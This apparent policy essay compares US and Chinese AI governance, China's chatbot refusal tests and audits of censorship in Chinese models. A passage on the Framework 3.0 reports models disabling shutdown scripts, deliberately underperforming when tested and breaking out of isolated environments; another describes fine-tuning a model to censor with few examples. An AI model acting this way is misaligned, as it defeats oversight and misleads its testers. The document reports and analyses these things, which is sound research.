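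Kimmel interviewed only thirteen people, whom he found through his own professional contacts and referrals. If one of the seven officials had changed a rating from 2 to 4, the group's average would have shifted by almost 0.3 on a five-point scale, so the exact ranking means little. The gap between the two groups is more believable because it runs the same way on nearly every topic and has an obvious explanation, which is that the officials had watched governments fail to cooperate. According to Kimmel, past AI talks turned into an airing of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

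Kimmel's remark that the two sides "will never agree" on censorship is his own judgement, not a poll result. It is a strong prediction from someone who wants the talks to succeed, and the record since Geneva fits it. It also weakens the fear that safety talks will lead to joint censorship, since officials who expect never to agree on a subject have little reason to put it in a text. He advises Washington to develop countermeasures at home and spread American AI abroad.

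Kimmel took some of his topics from *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), in which Siddiqui, Ibrahim, Loke and colleagues compared more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries in their original languages. They sorted the contents using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies. They then looked for overlap in the risks each side worries about and the ways each side proposes to govern them.

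The study found strong or moderate overlap on several points. Both countries worry about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems, want many kinds of organisation to take part in governance, and expect AI itself to improve safety. The study's summary does not list false content among the overlaps. Even if it did, the overlap might be only in the wording, as with *anquan*. American and Chinese documents could both list disinformation as a risk but call for different responses, with one asking for false content to be labelled and the other for the people who spread it to be arrested.

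Writers at Brookings, an American think tank, reach a similar conclusion for reasons of negotiating tactics. They would start with a few narrowly defined model risks that both sides can treat as technical problems, and leave red lines and limits on release until some trust returns. A Tsinghua scholar quoted in the newsletter AI Safety in China calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and prefers exchanges on safety evaluation, scenario exercises and incident communication. The scholar also suggests a dialogue on terminology, which seems the most useful of these ideas for the problem of *anquan*, because officials who had to define "AI safety" in both languages would quickly find out whether it includes rumours.

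### Disinformation as an accusation

Dong Ting, an assistant professor at the same Tsinghua centre as Xiao, has watched these dialogues for years. Dong (2026) writes in *Beyond Accusation* that the agenda has grown to include military AI, frontier models, biosecurity and cybersecurity, while disinformation "has barely entered the conversation". When it comes up in international discussions, it is usually as an accusation.

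Both sides have a basis for their accusations. In April 2023 American prosecutors charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security with using fake social media accounts to harass Chinese dissidents abroad and spread propaganda. The same ministry published the list of flood rumours in July 2026. A few months after the charges, Meta removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts from a network that researchers call Spamouflage. Meta linked the network to people associated with Chinese law enforcement and called it the largest known cross-platform operation of its kind, though few real users had engaged with it.

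AI has since made such work cheaper. Microsoft reported in September 2023 that Chinese-linked accounts had blamed the wildfires in Hawaii on a secret American "weather weapon", using pictures that appeared to be AI-made. In April 2024 it reported that a Chinese-linked group had circulated faked audio of Terry Gou, the founder of Foxconn, endorsing a candidate in Taiwan's presidential election. Beijing denies running such operations.

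The best-documented American case is a US military campaign in the Philippines. Reuters reported in June 2024 that the military had used at least 300 fake Twitter accounts to discredit Chinese masks, test kits and the Sinovac vaccine, which was the first vaccine available to most Filipinos. The campaign began in 2020 under Trump, continued into the first months of Biden's presidency, and spread to Central Asia and the Middle East. The Pentagon did not deny it, and pointed out that China had falsely blamed the United States for the pandemic. Meta had already removed a smaller network in 2022 that it linked to people associated with the American military.

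Reuters reported in March 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false identities on Chinese social media to turn opinion against Xi's government. Former officials told Reuters that the stories the CIA spread, about corruption for instance, were based in fact. If so, the posts were not disinformation as defined earlier, because only the speaker's identity was false. Chinese censors would have removed them regardless, and an agreement against "disinformation" would have let Beijing describe that censorship as enforcing the agreement.

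These operations explain why the subject rarely gets beyond accusation. Accusing someone of disinformation means accusing them of intending to deceive, and in a bilateral meeting the accused is often the other government. Kimmel makes a related point about the two countries' 2015 pledge on commercial cyber theft, where neither trusted the other to judge intent. Offering to stop an operation also amounts to admitting it, which is damaging for a government.

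Washington and Beijing have traded accusations about disinformation in public. In September 2023, the State Department accused China of spending billions of dollars a year on manipulating information abroad, and the Chinese foreign ministry responded by calling the United States an "empire of lies". In April 2024, less than three weeks before the Geneva meeting on AI, Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, told CNN in Beijing that Washington had seen attempts to influence and arguably interfere with the coming American election.

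The published evidence is also lopsided. American companies and prosecutors exposed the Chinese operations, and American journalists exposed the Pentagon's. No newspaper in China could investigate its own government in this way, so a comparison of known cases can't show which country does more. Negotiators on each side may sincerely believe that the other country's record is worse.

### Three steps that avoid the question of truth

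Dong thinks cooperation is still possible if the two governments begin with stability and leave aside the question of who is telling the truth. A convincing fake takes minutes to make, while professional forensic checks take days or weeks. Governments that distrust each other can mistake an unverified video for an organised operation by the other side within hours. Dong's model is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in June 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when one message from Khrushchev to Kennedy took nearly twelve hours to receive and decode. The hotline gave leaders a few more hours in later crises, beginning with the Six-Day War of 1967, though it settled none of the Cold War's disputes.

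The first proposal is therefore that the two governments add an arrangement to their existing crisis channels so that, during a major incident involving AI-made content, they could consult for a few hours before responding politically. Officials would hold back their own statements, but nobody would have to delete a post, so the arrangement carries little risk of censorship in the United States. In China the government can also hold back the press and the platforms, and a pause could easily become a few hours in which censors removed real footage, as they did after the Gyirong flood. The arrangement also assumes that neither government made the fake. A government that had made it could use the consultation to mislead the other.

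Dong's second step is to make the two countries' technical standards for provenance compatible, so that a source label attached in one country can be read in the other. This is meant to let either side trace which tool produced a video and whether anyone altered it. Tracing would have exposed the fakes about Hawaii if their makers had used a tool that leaves a mark, but a state operation has good reason to avoid such tools. It would not have helped against the Pentagon's vaccine posts, where the problem was the false claims themselves.

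The third step is for each country to publish more authoritative records in machine-readable form. Dong expects future influence operations to target language models as well as people, because what circulates online today may turn up years later as background in a chatbot's answers. Dong also thinks that takedowns and labels cannot keep up with how fast people generate content, an unusual position for a scholar in a country that relies on both.

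Publishing more restricts no one else's speech, so it is milder than any takedown rule, and neither government needs the other's consent. The difficulty is deciding what counts as "authoritative". American and Chinese statistical agencies can both publish honest trade figures, and a model trained on them will give better answers. But governments also publish records on matters where they have something to hide. A model trained on official Chinese records of the Gyirong flood would learn the government's death toll, but the posts that questioned it would be missing from the Chinese internet data it learned from.

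## What do China's generative AI rules ask of a chatbot?

Deleted posts influence what a Chinese model learns, but the government also regulates chatbots directly. Before a company can release a chatbot to the public in China, it has to show officials that the model will decline some political questions and give acceptable answers to others. The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which seven central government agencies issued in July and which took effect on 15 August. The CAC is listed first among the signatories, which also include the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator.

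### What the Interim Measures require

The Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, whether through a chat window or a programming interface. Universities that train models for their own research and companies that use generative AI only internally are exempt. The Measures also cover foreign services that reach mainland users. If these services break the rules, the CAC can call on other agencies to take technical measures against them, which in practice means blocking.

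Article 4 requires providers and users to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", twelve ideals that the Communist Party adopted in 2012, including patriotism, harmony, democracy and freedom. These ideals are too broad to test a chatbot against, so the list of banned content in the same clause matters more. It covers incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, threats to national security, harm to the nation's image, separatism, and anything that undermines national unity or social stability. It also covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and "fake and harmful information". The rest of Article 4 is similar to EU rules, requiring providers to prevent discrimination and respect intellectual property, privacy and reputation.

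Article 9 makes providers responsible as "producers of online information content", so a company is responsible for what its chatbot writes much as a publisher is for its articles. It must also label generated images and video.

The CAC's draft of April 2023 was stricter than the final rules. Christodorescu, Craven and colleagues (2024) explain in *Securing the Future of GenAI* that it required companies to guarantee the truthfulness of training data and output, and that it covered every use of generative AI, including research. In the final text the agencies dropped the guarantee, limited the rules to public services and added articles that encourage innovation. Providers now have to take "effective measures" to make output more accurate and training data more truthful. Developers can do this, but they could not have guaranteed truthful output, because language models sometimes invent facts.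 Christodorescu and colleagues see the changes as a compromise between the Party's concern about unwanted content at scale, which it regards as the greatest threat from generative AI, and its desire to lead in the technology.

The Measures kept the ban on "fake and harmful information" but do not define the term. The distinction between disinformation and misinformation does not help a provider, because it depends on intent to deceive, which a chatbot does not have. A wrong date for a medieval battle is presumably fake but harmless. A death toll higher than the official one might count as both fake and harmful, so a provider that is liable for the answer has good reason to be cautious.

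### From training data to launch

Article 17 requires a company to complete a security assessment and a filing for its chatbot if the service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". A general-purpose chatbot almost certainly qualifies because it will discuss anything with anyone.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, contains the practical detail. The standard is recommended rather than mandatory, but its drafters wrote it to support filing, so a company would be unwise to ignore it. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and a research institute of the police ministry helped to draft it. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The drafters' English version uses "security",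 while the American translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety".

The company must first check its training data. Before collecting from a source, such as a website, it must check a random sample and reject the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy". It must sample again after collection. An overseas Chinese-language news site that often criticises the Party would probably fail, which would also exclude its weather reports and football results from the training data.

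The company then filters all the remaining data with keywords, human checks and classifiers (models that sort content into categories). People then check at least 4,000 items of each type of data, of which 96 per cent must be clean, and software checks at least a tenth of the data, of which 98 per cent must be clean. The company may use data from outside the mainland, including from Hong Kong and Taiwan, but must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data.

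Next the company builds a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it must update weekly, and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which it must update monthly. Testers put at least 1,000 of these questions to the model and judge the answers by hand. They also run at least 1,000 through automatic checks. The model passes if at least 90 per cent of its answers are free of all the risks the standard lists.

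The refusal set is a separate bank of at least 500 prompts that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300, and the model has to refuse 95 per cent of them. The Financial Times published test prompts written by researchers at Fudan University, one of the bodies that drafted the standard, and a reader's comment on Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* (2024) reproduces several. One asks for five attention-grabbing Twitter topics about cooperation between the United States and Taiwan.

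The company also needs at least 500 questions that the model is expected to answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. They cover China's political system, beliefs, national image, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health. A chatbot that avoided politics altogether would therefore fail. The CAC was already limiting refusals in its tests in 2024, according to press reports quoted in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. At that time, Baidu's Ernie chatbot was telling users to try a different question.

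Under this requirement, the model has to say something about China's political system, and its answer must contain nothing that "harms the national image". Officials therefore influence what the model asserts as well as what it leaves out. Studies of finished products have measured the effect. In one, published in PNAS Nexus and reported by Euronews (2026), Chinese chatbots were more likely than foreign ones to refuse political questions or answer them inaccurately.

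The company then files through the internet regulator's provincial office. Inspectors can ask it to explain where its data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work, and must keep commercial secrets confidential. The standard contains no procedure for outsiders to see the questions or the answers.

### Duties after launch

A provider that finds illegal output must stop and remove it, retrain the model and report it to the authorities. It must also warn or suspend users who do something illegal with the service, report them and keep records. If the man in Chongqing used a Chinese tool to make his flood video, its provider would have had these duties once it discovered what he had done.

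The chatbot must also screen what people type. The company announces a limit on how often users can enter illegal or unhealthy material, and suspends those who exceed it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that the limit was three improper questions in a row or five in a day. Under the current standard, companies choose their own limit, so this rule seems to have become a little looser.

The rules also cover models that run offline on a phone or laptop. These models need a built-in keyword filter that updates whenever the device goes online, and they must keep safety logs that the system can upload or export.

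Providers must accept users' complaints and publish a deadline for answering them, and anyone can report a service that breaks the rules. A user who is refused an answer could argue that the refusal broke the standard, under which a model should answer everything except obviously extreme questions and obvious attempts to obtain illegal content. But a provider can be penalised for giving a banned answer, and it faces no penalty for unnecessary refusals within the 5 per cent allowance.

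### Do the reported figures fit the standard?

The numbers Western writers usually quote come from one Wall Street Journal article. According to an extract on Language Log, people familiar with the process said that companies must prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 questions to test whether a model gives safe answers. They must also submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will decline, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann cite the same article for these figures, so they do not confirm them independently.

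The reported test banks are 10 to 35 times the 2,000 questions the standard requires, and the reported refusal sets are 10 to 20 times the required 500. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the standard sets a minimum and a company worried about its review has good reason to prepare much more. The article also appeared more than a year before the standard took effect. The lower figures have appeared in the press too, as in Keegan's *Chinese AI chatbots reportedly must answer 2,000 questions, prove censorship compliance*, which cites Wall Street Journal reporting of a 2,000-question test and a 95 per cent refusal rate.

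The claim that half the refusals are political is harder to check. The refusal set must include at least 20 questions on each of 17 risks in the standard. Eight of those risks, close to half, fall under "core socialist values", but the eight include terrorism and pornography. Only three are plainly about protecting the state, and they account for at least 60 questions out of 500, or 12 per cent. If half of a real refusal set is political, companies or the officials who advise them have gone well past what the standard requires.

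### The 31 risks

The standard has 31 categories of risk in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Western counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values (8) | Subverting state power or the socialist system; endangering national security or interests and harming the national image; separatism, or undermining unity and stability; terrorism or extremism; ethnic hatred; violence, obscenity or pornography; false and harmful information; other illegal content | Partial, mainly for terrorism, hatred and some violent or obscene material |
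| Discrimination (9) | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health; other | Close |
| Commercial violations (5) | Intellectual property; business ethics; trade secrets; monopoly or unfair competition; other | Close |
| Rights of others (7) | Physical or mental health; likeness; reputation; honour; privacy; personal information; other | Close |
| Specialised services, such as medical advice (2) | Grossly inaccurate content; unreliable content | Close to the EU's accuracy duties for high-risk uses |

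Most of the list would cause little controversy in Europe. Writing about the 2024 document that preceded the standard, CSET judged that concerns such as algorithmic bias, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement are widely recognised internationally, while the guidelines on questions about China's political system and history are specific to a tightly censored internet.

Fraud has no category of its own, although both Western and Chinese police worry about fraud that uses AI-cloned voices and faces. A provider would have to fit fraud under business ethics, false information or "other" illegal content.

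The rules give the first group of risks more weight than its share of the categories would suggest. Each of its eight risks needs at least 200 keywords, while each kind of discrimination needs 100. The rules require no keywords for privacy or intellectual property, and no questions about either in the refusal set. The first group covers pornography and terrorism as well as subversion, so the priority is not purely political. Still, a developer with a fixed budget will work harder to stop the model from insulting the state than to stop it from revealing someone's address.

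The pass marks also allow a model to fail a whole category. A category with the minimum 50 questions makes up 2.5 per cent of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail every question on terrorism and still reach 90 per cent overall. The same is true of the refusal test, where a category with 20 of the 500 questions makes up 4 per cent and the model may miss 5 per cent. This design suits a regulator who wants to reduce the general level of unwanted speech, not one worried about a single catastrophic answer. Officials may be stricter in their own tests.

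A companion standard for training data has the same mixture. CSET's note on the draft, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, points out that the drafters' idea of safety includes protecting people's physical safety and preventing disinformation, but also censoring content that criticises Party rule or shows China in an unflattering light.

### Where loss of control comes in

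The 31 risks include no category for help with building a weapon, for cyberattacks or for a model that escapes human control. The closest is harm to another person's physical health. Chinese regulators deal with these dangers mainly in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the committee that sets national cybersecurity standards and also proposed the chatbot standard, has issued a new version of the framework every September since 2024.

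The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework was meant to put Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative into effect and to build consensus on AI safety among governments, companies and researchers, according to the committee's English text in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards. *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, SESEC's summary of the second version, lists finer risk classes and a way of grading risks as the main changes. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) saw growing concern in the second version about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Party's "unwavering focus" on information content.

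Loss of control is much more prominent in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The preface says that AI already shows signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. The framework makes preventing loss of control one of its five principles and calls for research into common guidelines on catastrophic risk.

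They also report three kinds of behaviour. Some models kept working after an order to shut down by changing or disabling the shutdown script. Others performed worse on purpose when they detected a test. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of an isolated environment and into real systems outside it. AI safety researchers in London or San Francisco would recognise all of these examples.

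The Framework also covers content. Its list of model risks puts attackers who trick a model into producing illegal information directly before models that deceive their testers and ignore instructions. It warns that false or biased training data can distort a model's values and lead to illegal output. The infrastructure section lists unnamed countries' use of export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software as a safety risk, so an American negotiator who agreed to discuss "the risks in the Framework" would be agreeing to discuss American trade policy.

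### The same agencies with different powers

The same document therefore covers both catastrophic and ideological risks, and largely the same institutions handle both. The CAC guided the drafting of the framework's third version, and its data and technology centre took part, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The national computer emergency response centre led the work on the second version, according to MLex's *China updates AI safety framework to refine risk controls* (2025). It is also among the drafters of the chatbot standard.

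The two texts differ in legal force. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the Framework is guidance and not compulsory law, although regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. The chatbot standard has pass marks, and a provider needs the filing before launch. So a chatbot can be blocked before launch for answering too many forbidden political questions, while none of the standard's tests checks whether it would resist being switched off. Western governments have also left much of the testing for such dangers voluntary, but they don't require a political test.

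AI safety and information control may be easier to separate in China's diplomacy than in its domestic rules. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* suggests that the CAC uses the yearly updates to keep its influence over AI safety, but will probably stick to domestic regulation while the new World AI Cooperation Organization represents China internationally. If so, foreign officials could discuss runaway models with Chinese representatives who do not run refusal tests. However, the CAC was part of China's delegation in Geneva in 2024, which is a reason to doubt this forecast.

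### How seriously does Beijing take catastrophic risk?

In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the Party's main newspaper, Yi Zeng urged caution about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Zeng is a Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley. He wanted an international body to coordinate AI governance, and said it would be better to slow down a little than to rush humanity into irreversible danger. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), the English version, appeared in February with the subtitle "Better slow than sorry". Zeng distinguished between two problems that the regulators' documents treat together. He said developers can deal with privacy leaks and false information in the short term by repeatedly attacking, defending and evaluating their models. He thought the real long-term difficulty was aligning a superintelligent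 system with human expectations, and doubted that training on human feedback would be enough.

Officials are less consistent. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic researchers had drawn attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. But *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Beijing has also dismissed some such warnings as "fearmongering" and treats calls to slow AI down as attempts to hold China back. Both attitudes can be sincere, since a government may fear losing control of AI and also suspect a rival of exploiting that fear.

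A commentary from Tsinghua CISS, where Xiao and Dong work, applies that suspicion to the United States, Europe and China alike. It argues that American talk of "existential risks" from frontier models presents Silicon Valley companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. Europe prefers to talk about ethics and trustworthy AI, which extends its expertise in regulating data. China calls AI safety a global public good, a phrase that challenges Western dominance.

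### Reasons Chinese officials and scholars give

In Article 1 of the Measures, the agencies say they aim to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations. Commentators have stressed the first aim. Wang Peng, quoted in Securities Daily soon after the Measures came out, argued that they gave companies legal boundaries to work within and that commercial services could now follow. His argument is reasonable, since companies are slow to launch products when they don't know what will get them shut down, and the narrower final text doesn't cover research and internal uses.

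Wen argues that innovation without safety brings society little benefit and can do more harm than good, so protective measures should be proportionate to the risk. Wen also expects companies that follow the Framework voluntarily to earn more trust from customers. Wen is particularly concerned about AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, because what they do online can now cause harm in the physical world.

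Zou and Zhang, legal scholars in Sydney and Beijing, write that the Measures are meant to reduce risks from public-facing services, particularly risks to "information content safety and security". The best case for that aim starts with scale, because a chatbot can give the same wrong answer to millions of people during a flood. The panic buying of 2026 showed what false reports can do. A Western regulator might accept this as a reason to demand accuracy in an emergency, or to hold the provider responsible for harm.

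That reason is much weaker for the categories that protect the state. A chatbot's true account of how officials handled the Gyirong flood could harm the national image, but it would not cause panic buying. Neither Wang's case for legal certainty nor Wen's case for proportionate protection depends on banning such an answer. Without those categories, companies would have the same certainty and fewer questions to prepare.

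## Do safety training and censorship use the same methods?

Safety training and censorship use largely the same methods. A Chinese company that needs its chatbot to pass the refusal test can use techniques that American laboratories developed to stop a model from explaining how to make a bomb. Researchers call this work alignment, which means making an AI system behave as its developers intend. Ball and Hackemann argued in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, that these methods can serve any purpose. They compared alignment with nuclear physics, which led to both power stations and the atomic bomb.

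Ball and Hackemann think both governments and the companies that train the largest models could misuse alignment. Governments can order companies to match official views, and the companies can push their own views without any order. Every kind of alignment suppresses or changes some answers, so Ball and Hackemann need a way to tell misuse from ordinary safety work. Besides the lack of recourse mentioned earlier, they count as misuse any use that violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression and access to information. On this test, training a model to hide the killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 is misuse, and training it to withhold bomb instructions is not. They concede that hate speech is harder to judge, because societies draw the line in different places.

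### Three stages of control

Ball and Hackemann sort the methods by the stage at which a developer applies them, and rate what each stage demands.

| | Filtering training data | Training on preferences or principles | Filters at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights (its learned parameters) | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
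| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of change | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

A language model gets most of its knowledge from a huge collection of text that developers clean before training. Western developers also use the keyword lists and classifiers that the Chinese standard calls for, for example to remove adult websites. A keyword filter can remove a named event fairly easily, but removing a viewpoint, such as sympathy for Taiwanese independence, takes a good classifier. Filtering has a deep effect because a model cannot repeat information missing from its training data unless later training or the user supplies it. Changing the filter is expensive because the developer has to train the model again from scratch. The Chinese state both restricts access to training data and supplies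 its own. In 2023 the authorities blocked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets, and People's Daily has built a "mainstream values corpus" of approved text for training.

After this first training, developers teach the model how to behave. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and developers train the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. A censor could use the same method by choosing people with suitable opinions to compare the answers. Other methods replace the people with a written text. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a list of principles, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment trains a model to reason about a written policy before it answers. Rewriting a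 list takes less work than collecting new judgements. In May 2024 the CAC announced plans for a chatbot whose guidelines include Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy. Training of this kind changes the model's weights, so its effects remain when other people download the model, although those people can remove some of the effects with further training.

Developers can control a model's answers during use without changing its weights. They can place hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before each conversation, and they can use classifiers to check questions and answers. Financial Times reporters saw a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught it.

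In the best-known American case, which involved no government, Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from his company's chatbot, Grok, that he disagreed with. The chatbot's answers soon moved towards his politics, apparently because of changes to its system prompt. Some of those changes, including an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", also led to antisemitic answers and praise of Hitler. Controlling a chatbot through its system prompt takes little work, but it can be imprecise.

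### One pipeline, two lists

Suppose a developer has to make a model refuse every request on a list. The work might go like this:

1. Engineers choose keywords for the topic and filter the training text with them and a classifier.
2. Staff write prompts on the topic, pair each with a refusal, and train the model on the pairs.
3. Engineers train another classifier on similar prompts, and it checks questions and answers in the live service.
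4. Testers put fresh prompts to the model and count the refusals. To pass the Chinese refusal test, the model must decline 285 out of 300.

A team that trains a model to refuse questions about nerve agents can use the same methods to make it refuse questions about the Tiananmen killings. The training code, classifier design, refusal sentence, scoring script and pass mark all stay the same. The team replaces the keywords, which were names of chemicals, and writes new prompts. Instead of asking how to make or spread the poison, the prompts ask how many people died or who gave the order. The team also needs political staff in place of chemists.

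The second step takes very few training examples. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 examples meant to improve a model's reasoning and mixed in answers about Taiwan that gave the official line, written by R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They then trained a small Qwen model, made by Alibaba, on the mixture. With 30 such answers added, the model gave censored replies to 95.5 per cent of 200 new questions about Taiwan, and its scores on maths and science tests hardly suffered. With only ten added examples, a fixed refusal sentence worked better than R1's own answers, producing censored replies to 98.5 per cent of questions against 82 per cent. The model also began to censor other sensitive topics that the researchers had not added. Nothing in this method is specific to Taiwan, and ten refusals about nerve agents would probably teach a model about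 as quickly.

Safety training and censorship cover different topics, and this leads to one difference in practice. A model can refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, because there is no government-approved answer to give instead. On political questions, a government often wants the model to give an approved answer. Naseh and colleagues studied 10,030 English prompts that R1 censored and found that 97.3 per cent of the replies were stock statements favourable to China and 2.7 per cent were plain refusals.

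### Telling the lists apart from outside

Outsiders can normally see a model's answers but not the list of restricted topics behind them. One way around this is to compare several models. Naseh and colleagues call a refusal "global censorship" when R1 and models from other developers all decline, and "local censorship" when only R1 does. For example, every major model refuses to help with nerve agents, but American models will discuss Tiananmen.

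Naseh's team found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83 per cent of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. Many of these prompts asked for something dangerous in a Chinese setting, so a simple count of refusals would have wrongly suggested that OpenAI was censoring on Beijing's behalf. The researchers therefore dropped any prompt that at least one of three reference models flagged as unsafe. The weakness of their method is that it treats what most developers do as the standard. It would count a taboo shared by every developer as safety, and a developer's unusually strict but sincere rules on biology would look like censorship.

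Another solution is to change only the country in a request. A recipe for a nerve agent is as dangerous in Atlanta as in Shanghai, so a safety rule should give the same result in both. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this test to recent models in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in sets of three that covered China, a foreign democracy and an invented place. The requests in each set differed only in the city names and the word for the government.

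Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1 per cent of English-language requests about China, 24.0 per cent of those about a foreign country and 28.5 per cent of those about an invented one. Kimi offered a practical plan when a user wanted to organise a petition in a Canadian city, but pointed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese.

The refusals also followed a pattern known from Chinese social media, where earlier research found that censors tolerate some criticism but remove posts that might lead people to organise. The Chinese models refused 59.7 per cent of requests that involved organising others and 32.6 per cent of those that only expressed an opinion. When the activity supported the government, they still refused 53.7 and 23.6 per cent respectively, which concerns about dangerous capabilities do not explain.

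American models also treat China differently, though, so the country test is less clear-cut than it looks. GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash together refused 22.9 per cent of the requests about China and none of those about a foreign democracy. The Chinese models differ from them in the size of this gap. One possible reason for the American models' refusals is the risk to the user, since organising a petition in Beijing can be dangerous, but the experiment did not test why the models refused.

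Liu and colleagues also made a cruder comparison, which shows that raw refusal rates prove little. They matched 58 harmful political requests, on matters such as rigging elections, with 58 equally harmful non-political ones. The refusal rate for political requests minus the rate for non-political ones was 18.4 percentage points higher for the Chinese models than for the American ones. But almost a quarter of the possible ways of assigning the eight models to two groups gave a difference at least that large, and the difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

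The most direct way to tell safety training from censorship is to read the list of questions a model is trained to refuse. Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors. A developer has a good reason to keep detailed prompts about nerve agents private, because they could teach someone how to hurt people. That reason wouldn't justify a government hiding a list of forbidden questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests, which carries no such risk.

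### How often do Chinese models hold back?

Audits of the same company's models have produced very different numbers, mainly because the researchers chose different prompts and counted different things.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, took 646 topics from China Digital Times' archive of censored articles and asked R1, in Chinese, to comment on each. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. Twelve topics, or 1.9 per cent, produced an error or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning mentioned the subject but the answer contained none of its keywords. Twenty harmless comparison topics, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics, had neither problem. Some of the 72 answers may have paraphrased the subject, which a keyword count would miss.

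In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models in Chinese and English, a hundred times each. When prompted in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10 per cent (ChatGLM) and 60 per cent (BaiChuan) of the time, while no model from outside China refused more than 2.8 per cent. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics, so a general difference in quality or caution is unlikely to explain it. Some wrong answers were worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology.

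| Audit | DeepSeek model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | R1 | 10,030, chosen because R1 censored them in English | Censored when translated: Chinese 99.6%, Korean 81.3%, Farsi 61.2% |
| Naseh and colleagues | V3 | The same, in English | 13.4% censored |
| Qiu and colleagues | R1 | 646 censored topics, in Chinese | 1.9% blocked or empty; about 11% of answers dropped the topic |
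| Pan and Xu | DeepSeek (2025) | 145 questions on Chinese politics, in Chinese | About 36% refused; about 22% completely inaccurate |

The near-total rates in the first row overstate how often R1 censors prompts about China, because the researchers had kept only prompts that it censored. Qiu's low refusal rate understates censorship, since a stock reply repeating the official position on Taiwan would contain the keyword and not count as a refusal.

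In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the Chinese models avoided the request without openly refusing in 23 per cent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 per cent in English. An American agency that tested a Chinese model in English and counted only refusals would miss much of what users writing in Chinese experience.

R1 also censored its answers when people downloaded it and ran it on their own machines. According to Naseh and colleagues, it was the first model in which anyone had seen this, since earlier cases involved chatbots on company websites. But the six smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output censored at most 0.3 per cent of the same prompts.

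### Slant that no developer chose

Training data can also lead a model to favour a government. In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, for passages that matched news articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found 3.1 million matching documents, or 1.64 per cent of the total, about 41 times the number from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, because people copy the text to other sites.

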